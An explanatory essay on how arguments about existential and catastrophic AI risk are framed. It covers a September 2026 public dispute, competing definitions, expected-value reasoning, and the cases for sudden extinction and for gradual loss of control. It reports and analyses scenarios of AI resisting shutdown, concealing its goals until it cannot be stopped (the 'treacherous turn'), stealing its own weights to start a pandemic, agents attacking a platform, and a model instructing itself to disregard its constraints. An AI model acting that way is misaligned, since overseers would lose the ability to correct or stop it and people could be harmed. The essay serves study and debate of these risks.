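# How arguments about civilisation-scale risk from AI are framed

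## What counts as an existential or catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. Philosophers gave both terms their present meaning in the 2000s, with asteroids, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and some still hypothetical machines in mind, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) later adopted them. People now use the terms to argue about whether advanced AI could end or cripple civilisation, how that might happen, and how much weight to give a small chance of it. But they often use one word for several different events, which causes much of the public disagreement.

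### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, after three years training models at OpenAI and then there. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (roughly, getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly agreed, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* notes that this was his personal view, not an Anthropic figure. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), meaning the probability someone gives that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though usage varies.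 Which outcomes Hubinger's estimate covers is a separate question from how far to trust it.

Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies improve their models at a rate safety work could match, rather than stop training them. He also called for outside evaluators working inside each company, and for agreements first among firms in democracies and then among governments.

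The reply came on 14 September, when Donald Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and told the audience over speakerphone that the whole thing was a hoax. Huang called Coxon courageous but complained of a false choice between fast innovation and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*. Later that week he told CBS News that there was a "0 per cent chance" of the world ending in 2030 (King, 2026, *There's '0% chance' that world will end in 2030*).

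It looks like a plain disagreement about one proposition. It wasn't.

The estimates cover different periods. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years, which run to 2036. Huang's estimate of zero extends only to 2030, so a reader could accept both his number and Hubinger's. Huang himself would not accept Hubinger's because, according to King, he denies that the technology poses any extinction risk. The different periods are easily confused. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* applies Hubinger's 10% to "this decade", though the article later gives the correct period.

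Coxon and Hubinger fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Both said that current models pose no threat of extinction, and Coxon told CNN that the worst these models could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure.

The number of deaths in these warnings also varies. Hubinger referred to the death of all humans. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, widened the claim to extinction or something "similarly bad" in a post reproduced in LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned of a permanent loss of control in which "most people could die", according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*. Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems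 that act against their wishes. If 90% of humanity died, some 800 million people would be left. Yet *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported Christiano's statement as support for a warning of extinction. By November, Christiano was describing a different threshold. In a podcast published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That is the probability of a capability, so it isn't comparable with Hubinger's probability of a death toll.

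Amodei's most concrete example was far more modest. He described a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could become possible within six to twelve months and put the cost at hundreds of billions of dollars, with worse to follow if capabilities grow without matching safeguards. The risks his essay lists are loss of control, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption.

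Trump grouped all of these risks together in a post that appears in International Business Times' *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk*, calling AI taking over the world, destroying humanity "and all other things bad" a single hoax. He also described robots marching to get rid of us, which HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax* remarked is hardly what Amodei was worried about. Huang objected instead to the forecasting, saying that such predictions are "not grounded in science", according to Raj (2026), in *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*. That objection is difficult to reconcile with a forecast of exactly zero.

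Some sceptics also fear large-scale harms. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible scenario for extinction in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in August that concern about AI was overstated and that the bigger danger was control passing to a single entity or government, according to a survey of the debate in Financial Express. Some definitions of existential catastrophe include such a concentration of control.

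### The definitions

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. In such a case, Bostrom wrote, an adverse outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

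In 2002 permanence was part of the meaning of "terminal". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) treats it separately, by extending scope beyond the global to the trans-generational (many generations) and the pan-generational (all or almost all generations to come). Severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic loss in the quality of life. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing. A dark age that ruined every life on Earth for two centuries and then lifted would not qualify.

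Bostrom also described four kinds of existential catastrophe, all defined in terms of technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation has roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature it could ever achieve. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity, survive but never reach it (permanent stagnation), reach it in a dismally flawed form (flawed realisation), or reach it in good order and then ruin its prospects (subsequent ruination). By this definition, even a peaceful and contented world would be an existential catastrophe if it stayed at the technical level of 1900 for ever. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021) objected that such definitions assume a contested, techno-utopian view of what the future is for, and they wanted researchers to study extinction separately from that view.

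Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, dropped technological maturity from the definition. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which consists of all the futures still open to us. Ord distinguished extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In a collapse, people survive but lose civilisation everywhere and cannot rebuild it. In a dystopia, civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible form. Neither counts if humanity could recover from it. A dystopia may arise without anyone wanting it, through competition that no one could stop. A small group may also enforce it on everyone else, or most people may want it at the time because they have made a moral mistake and locked it in.

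Global catastrophic risk is a looser notion than existential risk. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008), in their introduction to the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, applied the term to risks that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, and gave rough thresholds. A disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake, falls short. One that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses is a global catastrophe, even if some region escapes unharmed. They deliberately left the term vague between those points. Drafters of AI laws later borrowed the idea of numerical thresholds but set them much lower. Covid-19 meets Bostrom and Ćirković's upper threshold, since the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone.

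Existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks in this scheme, but an existential catastrophe is harder to confirm. Statisticians can count deaths and financial losses a year or two after an event. Whether the event was existential depends on everything that happens afterwards, so no one could observe that a collapse was unrecoverable, at least not for a great many generations, and no one would be left to observe an extinction.

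### Five outcomes sorted

In the first of five hypothetical scenarios, a pandemic kills 10% of all people, about 830 million, and the world economy recovers in fifty years. In the second, a botnet does $500 billion of damage and kills very few people. In the third, a war and the famine after it kill 99% of humanity, and the survivors never rebuild anything larger than a village. In the fourth, a world tyranny takes power without bloodshed, keeps everyone fed, and uses surveillance to ensure no one can ever remove it. In the fifth, AI systems kill every human being and then build a thriving civilisation of their own.

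| Outcome | Existential, by Bostrom (2013) | Existential, by Ord (2020) | Global catastrophe, by Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic kills 10%, then recovery | No | No | Yes | No |
| Botnet, $500 billion in damage | No | No | Unclear: between the thresholds | No |
| 99% die, no rebuilding | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Permanent tyranny, no deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes by the general wording, not by the thresholds | No |
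| AI kills everyone and thrives | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |

The pandemic would be the deadliest event in history, but neither Bostrom nor Ord would call it existential. Ord discusses the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, and European civilisation survived it. The tyranny would count as existential even though it kills no one. It doesn't meet the numerical thresholds for a global catastrophe, but Bostrom and Ćirković plainly meant to include such cases, since their collection has a chapter on totalitarianism by the economist Bryan Caplan.

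The last row is the strangest, because Bostrom's definition protects "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would seem to include machines that people built. If those machines had a desirable future, the killing of all humans might not count under it. Ord's definition has the same problem, since he uses "humanity" to include any new moral agents we give rise to. Almost nobody in the September dispute would accept this result. The short definition of existential risk avoids it by naming human extinction outright, so the event counts whatever the machines do next.

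The same tests can be used to classify the claims made in September. Amodei's botnet, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, falls in the range that Bostrom and Ćirković left vague. Christiano's permanent loss of control could be existential on Ord's terms even if most people survived, because people who can never regain control have lost most of the futures once open to them. If the concentrated power that Zuckerberg fears became impossible to remove, it would be Ord's enforced dystopia, whether or not a rogue AI was involved.

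### From existential risk studies to AI safety

Worry about intelligent machines is older than the term "existential risk". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It would design better machines, which would design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Coxon and Christiano both still described this mechanism in 2026.

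Arguments about superhuman AI took shape on online forums in the 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to popularise the safety concern, at first expected such AI to be friendly. Bostrom's 2002 paper then included AI in a general list of existential risks. It classed a badly programmed superintelligence as a sudden disaster, alongside nuclear war and engineered pathogens, but it also listed slow disasters, such as the gradual erosion of human values through competition. The sudden kind got most of the attention for the next two decades.

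Research institutes followed, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on AI to the 2008 collection. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) brought the argument to a wide readership, including some people who ran technology companies.

Engineers needed a more tractable version of the problem. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents in machine learning and said that these could be discussed usefully without invoking superintelligence. Christiano was a co-author, and Chivers calls the paper influential. The field of AI safety grew out of both a philosophical literature about the loss of the entire future and an engineering literature about systems that do the wrong thing.

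In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the short text was meant to make that easier.

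The 2023 Statement on AI Risk gives no probability or date for extinction and doesn't explain how AI would cause it, so people who expected a sudden takeover could sign beside people who mainly feared engineered viruses. Its comparison of AI extinction risk to pandemics and nuclear war is loose, since most imaginable pandemics and many imaginable nuclear wars would be global catastrophes with survivors. The statement made it respectable to talk about extinction, and it made "extinction" the public name for a family of dangers, only some of which would kill everyone.

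### Expected value, tail risk and misalignment

Many arguments about these dangers rest on expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Take Hubinger's figure at its lower bound. A 10% chance that all 8.3 billion people die comes to an expected loss of

0.10 × 8.3 billion = 830 million lives.

A 10% chance of human extinction and a pandemic certain to kill 10% of humanity have the same expected loss of life. If deaths among people now alive are all that matters, the two are equally bad. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse must be counting something besides those deaths, most obviously the future that the pandemic's survivors would still have. The expected loss also can't be calculated without a probability of extinction, and if Huang is right, there is no scientific basis for one.

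Tail risk is the risk from rare, extreme outcomes at the end of a probability distribution. A hazard might kill 1,000 people a year in 999 years out of a thousand, and 100 million in the remaining year. The average would be about 101,000 deaths a year, but someone who had watched the hazard for a century would most likely have estimated 1,000. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when its extremes are rare but still likely enough that they can dominate the average. Deaths from pandemics and wars seem to follow this pattern, but human height does not, since no adult is ten times as tall as another. A long run of small AI accidents would be much less reassuring if AI risk were distributed like war deaths than if it were distributed like height.

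Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because doing so gets it across the room faster and its objective doesn't cover vases. The robot needs neither malice nor great intelligence to do this. Mint reported Christiano's worry that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, could in theory give AI agents a motive to seek power and conceal what they do, because both would help them collect more reward.

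Whether misalignment leads to catastrophe depends on how capable the system is and on what people do in the meantime to catch the fault. A misaligned robot might break a vase, but how much harm a misaligned superintelligence would do is disputed. Amodei drew the same distinction when he wrote about the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. He conceded that the damage was minimal, but argued that a similarly misaligned swarm with greater capabilities could have been catastrophic.

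### Five positions

Writers on the subject divide, with some overlap, into five positions.

1. Superintelligent AI would be a decisive risk: if developers build it by anything like present methods, they will lose control of it, and it will cause human extinction in one sudden, overwhelming event.
2. The greater danger is accumulative, because many smaller harms, or the slow replacement of people in the economy, culture and the state, could take away humanity's control of its future without any single moment of takeover.
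3. Policy should aim at measurable catastrophes short of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic or the failure of a power grid, which governments can define, insure against and prevent without settling whether everyone might die.
4. AI is a normal technology, which will spread over decades as electricity did, and societies can manage its dangers with ordinary regulation and with resilience, the capacity to absorb harm, adapt and recover.
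5. Talk of extinction serves the companies and people who already hold power over AI, and it draws attention away from the harms that their products do now.

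## The case that superintelligent AI would cause sudden extinction

Bostrom gave the argument for sudden extinction its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared our position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends more on humans than on themselves, and he thought we would probably get only one chance to build a superintelligent machine safely. But he phrased the title of the central chapter as a question, "Is the default outcome doom?"

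Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would defeat humanity as easily as chess programs defeat the best players. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In *The Problem*, an essay of August 2025, MIRI's research leadership put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively. Soares repeated the claim in September 2026, telling CNN, in a report that Scripps News republished, that he meant literally everyone would die and that he thought this the most likely outcome.

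The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind of danger decisive, as opposed to accumulative. The argument for it has five steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides a similar argument into six premises and gives each a probability.

### Why most goals would lead to conflict

The argument starts from what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A machine might be brilliant at physics and strategy and have no goal except making more paperclips. If the thesis is right, we can't count on a clever enough machine to work out that killing people is wrong and then refrain. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't establish which goals real systems will have.

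The second step is that most goals give a system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. MIRI's example is an AI with the goal of moving a ball up a hill. A person who gets in its way is an obstacle, as a wall would be. So is a person who tries to switch it off or give it a different goal, because either could stop it from moving the ball. The AI doesn't have to fear death or dislike people to treat them this way. MIRI uses "goal-oriented" to mean only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that produce a particular long-term result.

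MIRI argues that a superintelligence of this kind would have several reasons to get rid of humans. They use air, water, sunlight and food that could serve its goal, and they might build a second superintelligence to compete with it. Even if it didn't see them as a threat, waste and heat from its self-replicating factories could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligent AI might keep people around as trading partners. By Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything gains from trading with someone weaker. MIRI answers that the law fails when one side gains more by overpowering the other, and that people did not go on trading with horses once they had cars.

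A more serious objection is that modest goals need only modest means. A machine could make a million paperclips without taking over the Earth. Bostrom replied that a machine with the goal of making exactly a million could never be certain it had counted correctly, and might keep acquiring resources to check. His reply applies to a machine that tries to raise its probability of success without limit, but not to one that stops when the job is very probably done, as people usually do. So the second step depends on what sort of goals training produces, as well as on how capable the machine is.

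### What training produces

Developers build a modern AI model by arranging billions of numbers, called weights, and letting an algorithm adjust them until the model's behaviour scores well. They do not write goals into the model, and nobody can work out the resulting goals by inspecting the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe such systems as "grown, not crafted". The third step in their argument is that this process does not reliably instil the goals developers intend.

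MIRI's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes, and it produced people who like sugar and fat. Those tastes led our ancestors to good food, but now they lead us to junk food. MIRI concludes that even a simple and exact training target can produce a mind that pursues something else, and that the mismatch may show only when circumstances change. Choosing the right goal for an AI, which researchers call outer alignment, is already hard. MIRI sees a more basic problem, called inner alignment, which is that nobody knows how to put any particular goal into a superintelligence.

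Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, look at the results and add a clever test, whereas AI developers can do all of this and also have to sell useful products and obey the law. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests reveal only behaviour. A capable system with the wrong goal would have good reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. Good behaviour therefore can't support or refute their reply, because we would expect it whether the system's goals were right or wrong.

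Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that people could use AI to speed up alignment research. The book argues that any AI able to solve alignment would already be too clever to trust, and its website adds that humans can't tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is both capable enough to help and safe enough to use, but the book needs to rule it out to justify the confidence of its title.

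Many people accept everything in the argument except this third step. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose proponents expect overwhelmingly powerful superintelligence soon but assume that its operators will keep control of it. Someone who wants their own country to win an AI race and someone who wants to stop the race may therefore disagree about little except whether that control would hold.

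### Who would win

The fourth step is that a sufficiently superior system could win a conflict with humanity. As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that technology wouldn't advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time. But it expects such scientists to need fewer experiments, and to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes that they can test quickly.

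Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the step with a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of its own weights, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that the story requires somebody to be careless at each stage. Better security might have prevented the theft and kept Sable out of the laboratories, and cheaper AI models could have checked its messages for signs of a plot. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents that don't want Sable to win. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to align those agents either, so they might conspire with one another and leave humans out.

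*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* adds that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, since some subjects, such as the physics of producing energy, are so well understood that they leave little room for surprises. These objections show that the fourth step depends heavily on what the world is like when the machine arrives, but they don't show that the world will be ready.

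### Predicting the winner without the moves

Critics often ask how software would kill eight billion people, and some, including analysts at RAND, have examined the physical routes. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the Sable story but decline to predict a route. On their book's website, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they explain this with Stockfish, a leading chess program. You would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but you can easily predict that it will beat you.

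In chess this is sound, and one can even put a number on it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the program a rating of 3700, against a human record of 2882. Under the standard Elo formula, a player who is D points stronger has an expected score (with a draw counted as half a win) of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

An Elo gap of 818 points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 0.99 per game. The essay argues that Stockfish achieves this without understanding every position better than every human, so an AI might beat us without being better at everything.

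The 0.99 comes from a rating system based on an enormous number of past games. No comparable record exists for contests between AI and humanity.

Chess also gives both players equal pieces. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes an experiment in which an amateur played Stockfish, which started with some pieces missing, and could win if the handicap was large enough. Commenters on the post objected that Stockfish is a poor test because it assumes a perfect opponent and doesn't set traps for a weak one. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gave away his queen in every game of an online series and still reached a rating of 2500. Even so, predicting the winner requires knowing the players' material as well as their skill. An AI that relied on people for its electricity and computers would be like a player starting with very few pieces. The usual reply is that a clever AI would behave well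 and gather resources before starting a conflict it would otherwise lose, which brings back the question of whether anyone would notice.

It is also unclear how much extra intelligence helps outside chess. In noughts and crosses, it doesn't help beyond a low threshold, because any competent player can force a draw. Several commenters thought real life was at the opposite extreme, with so many possible actions that a small advantage in intelligence would be decisive. Another compared real life to forecasting the weather a year ahead, where a genius does hardly better than anyone else.

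The chess analogy supports the claim that a superintelligence would get what it was steering towards. It doesn't show that this would include our deaths, because the rules of chess already make the players' goals conflict. The earlier steps about goals and training have to support that part of the argument.

### Only one attempt

The last step in the argument is that there may be no second attempt. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky compares the problem to launching a space probe, which no mechanic can reach after launch. NASA's engineers therefore built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent one to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact, so they could not send a correction.

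Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two periods: Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and After, when it could succeed if it tried. All safe testing happens Before. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes their illustration of why this is a problem. Suppose you are thinking of making a colleague called Bob the dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. He behaves impeccably, but he knows the townspeople could still beat him up, so the trial may not show how he would behave with real power.

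An alignment researcher objected in the discussion that there will be many Bobs. One will do the work of an intern, a later one will manage a team, and another may run a town and then a province. If they had secret ambitions, some would surely fail to hide them. There would be no warning only if an early model kept quiet for the benefit of a model several generations later. The researcher could imagine people having many chances and missing them all, but not having only one. Defenders of the book replied that a system able to win has a reason to rebel that weaker systems lack, and that no safe experiment can reproduce that condition.

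Another participant remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A new environment matters only if it differs in a relevant way. The dispute is about how much of what people learn from weak systems will carry over to strong ones, and stories about Bob can't settle that. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, also leaves open whether there will be a single moment when AI systems first become able to overpower humanity.

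Anyone who accepts all five steps must believe that the outcome depends on the goals of the first system, or group of systems, that could win. A company might prevent many smaller accidents and still cause extinction if it got those goals wrong. Nobody could learn from the disaster itself. Grey and Segerie (2025) are right to call such learning impossible "by definition" in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, but that doesn't mean earlier failures teach little. People who hold this view tend to discount evidence from today's models. When the researcher on LessWrong asked what evidence might change their expectations, one person named near-zero failure rates on current safety tests, or a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, but added that even this probably wouldn't change their overall view.

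The framing also gives a strong reason to stop early. Soares told CNN that people might cross the point of no return without noticing. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* therefore calls a "wait and see" approach probably not survivable. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. If they are right, Amodei's proposal to keep training at a slower pace would only delay the disaster, unless the extra time were enough to solve alignment.

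### How fast AI could improve

A critic commenting on *The Problem* thought that MIRI's case relied on a very fast takeoff, a rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky denies that his argument requires AI to win instantly. He writes that German battalions crossed the Ardennes one after another in 1940, and France still had no time to rebuild its defences. He is right that gradual change can be too fast to react to. But the speed still matters a great deal, because slower progress gives researchers more generations of AI to study.

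In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that it rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth, since good ideas become harder to find and one slow stage can hold up a whole research process.

The argument on the other side uses what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. As Yampolskiy explains it in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next AI. Suppose each generation is 10% better than the last and also works 10% faster. If the first takes a year, the total time for all later generations as well is

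1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + … = 11 years.

Infinitely many generations would fit into eleven years. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Thorstad's point that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and adds that friction in finite systems usually bends such curves into an S shape well before they reach infinity.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh gave a counterexample in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If each improvement is half as large as the one before, a system that starts at 100 and first gains 50 will go to 150, then 175, then 187.5, but never pass 200, however many times it improves itself.

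None of this establishes where the curve would flatten. MIRI sees no reason for it to flatten near human ability, since the birth canal limited the size of human brains and computers have no such limit. Yampolskiy himself accepts that returns to self-improvement diminish quickly, yet he puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, according to Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Thorstad's objection mainly weakens the case for a sudden leap, and therefore the claim that we would have no time to learn. It gives much less reason to think that machines will never overtake us.

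### Language models and LeCun's objection

Bostrom wrote before modern language models existed, and the machine he described had a definite final goal, as a chess program does. A chatbot seems different because it learned from human writing, changes its manner from one prompt to the next, and will usually drop a task when a user asks. Critics argue that if capable AI can be like this, the picture of a ruthless maximiser may be wrong.

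MIRI replied in 2025 that ChatGPT's apparent lack of goals and its weakness at long projects were the same fact. Finishing a long project in an unpredictable world requires a system to work round obstacles without losing track of its aim. MIRI expected models to look more goal-directed as they improved at such work, and saw signs of this in OpenAI's o1. Later events partly support this view. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were persistent, and CNN reported in September that an unreleased OpenAI model had instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints". But the takeover argument depends on something much closer to a single goal that a system pursues across all its tasks and hides for years, and persistence on one task falls far short of that.

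Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the premise that AI would seek power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek dominance because evolution gave them a survival instinct, which AI need not acquire. This is a hopeful application of the orthogonality thesis, since if intelligence can go with any goal, it can go with harmless ones. MIRI's ball-on-the-hill example is meant to answer this argument by describing a machine that resists shutdown without any survival instinct. That answer works only if the machine pursues its goal strongly enough to try to prevent interruptions.

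LeCun still thinks the fear is misplaced. According to Scribner, he considers any estimate of doom a wild guess, but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He also doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, and favours machines with explicit objectives and built-in guardrails. If he is right about language models, Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about current techniques could be correct but never apply, and the danger would then depend on whether his guardrails held.

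## The case that control is lost gradually

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that civilisation could end without a moment when some AI system becomes able to overpower humanity. The argument for sudden extinction depends on such a moment, and Ord, too, wrote of existential catastrophe as a "decisive moment" in history. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many disruptions that are individually far from existential. They slowly weaken society until some further event sets off a collapse from which it can't recover. The systems involved may be ordinary ones, such as chatbots, trading programs and hacking tools, and none has to be superintelligent.

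*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control without a collapse. In its account, the economy keeps growing and governments keep governing, but neither depends much on people any more. Critics often discuss this account together with those that involve a collapse, though an objection that weakens one may not affect the other.

### Small harms and a threshold

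Kasirzadeh borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to others and may grow as it spreads. For example, a failed power station can overload its neighbours, which then fail too. Similarly, a faulty AI model can pass its errors to other programs that build on its output. In the last stage, the system reaches a threshold where a small further disturbance changes all of it abruptly, as a pane of glass withstands rising pressure and then shatters.

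She applies this to the economy, politics and the military, which also affect one another. Some feedback occurs within a single area, as when a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with even more surveillance.

Her paper has no equations, but a toy calculation shows the logic. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage to a society every year and the society can repair 12. Suppose also that damage left over from earlier years gets in the way, so that each unit of backlog lowers the yearly repair capacity by 0.1. A backlog of D at the start of a year then becomes

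D + 10 − (12 − 0.1D) = 1.1D − 2.

The tipping point is a backlog of 20 units of damage. If a disaster leaves 19 units, the society will slowly clear them all, but if it leaves 21, the backlog will grow every year. If the yearly damage then rises from 10 to 11.5, the tipping point drops from 20 to 5. Normal years look no different, because the society still repairs everything, but a shock it would once have survived easily can now ruin it.

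All of this assumes that damage makes repair harder. If disasters instead lead people to repair more, so that each unit of backlog adds 0.1 to capacity, then D becomes 0.9D − 2 and always shrinks. Both effects occur in real societies. A war can wreck a country's tax offices, and a great fire can lead a city to found a fire brigade. Much of the dispute over gradual scenarios is about which effect would be stronger. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to test the feedback with simulations and leaves them to find the real thresholds.

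### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called the perfect storm MISTER. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By 2040, in her story, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack networked refrigerators and mirrors to build botnets. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. America and China lead rival blocs with separate financial systems. People assume someone is watching them and keep their opinions to themselves.

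Civilisation survives all of this until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Already unstable markets collapse. Riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

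The earlier harms matter because each has removed something the world would have used to recover. A government that tells people to stay at home and wait for the power to return needs them to believe it. The split between the blocs makes it less likely that one will send engineers to the other.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This explains why a collapse might be global but not why it would be permanent, and Covid-19 is an awkward example because the world economy recovered from it. The blackout would also switch off many of the AI systems that had been doing the damage. She allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that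 needn't be existential, and the 2040 story supports that version much better.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues ask why large institutions treat people tolerably well. One reason is that people control them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions can't work without people. Companies need workers, whose wages also make them customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a cultural movement needs people to carry it on, so one that ruins everybody who joins tends not to last.

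If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, people are no longer needed, which removes an incentive to look after them. Their deliberate control also weakens, because without wages they can't influence companies through what they buy. Once one system stops serving people, other systems become harder to correct.

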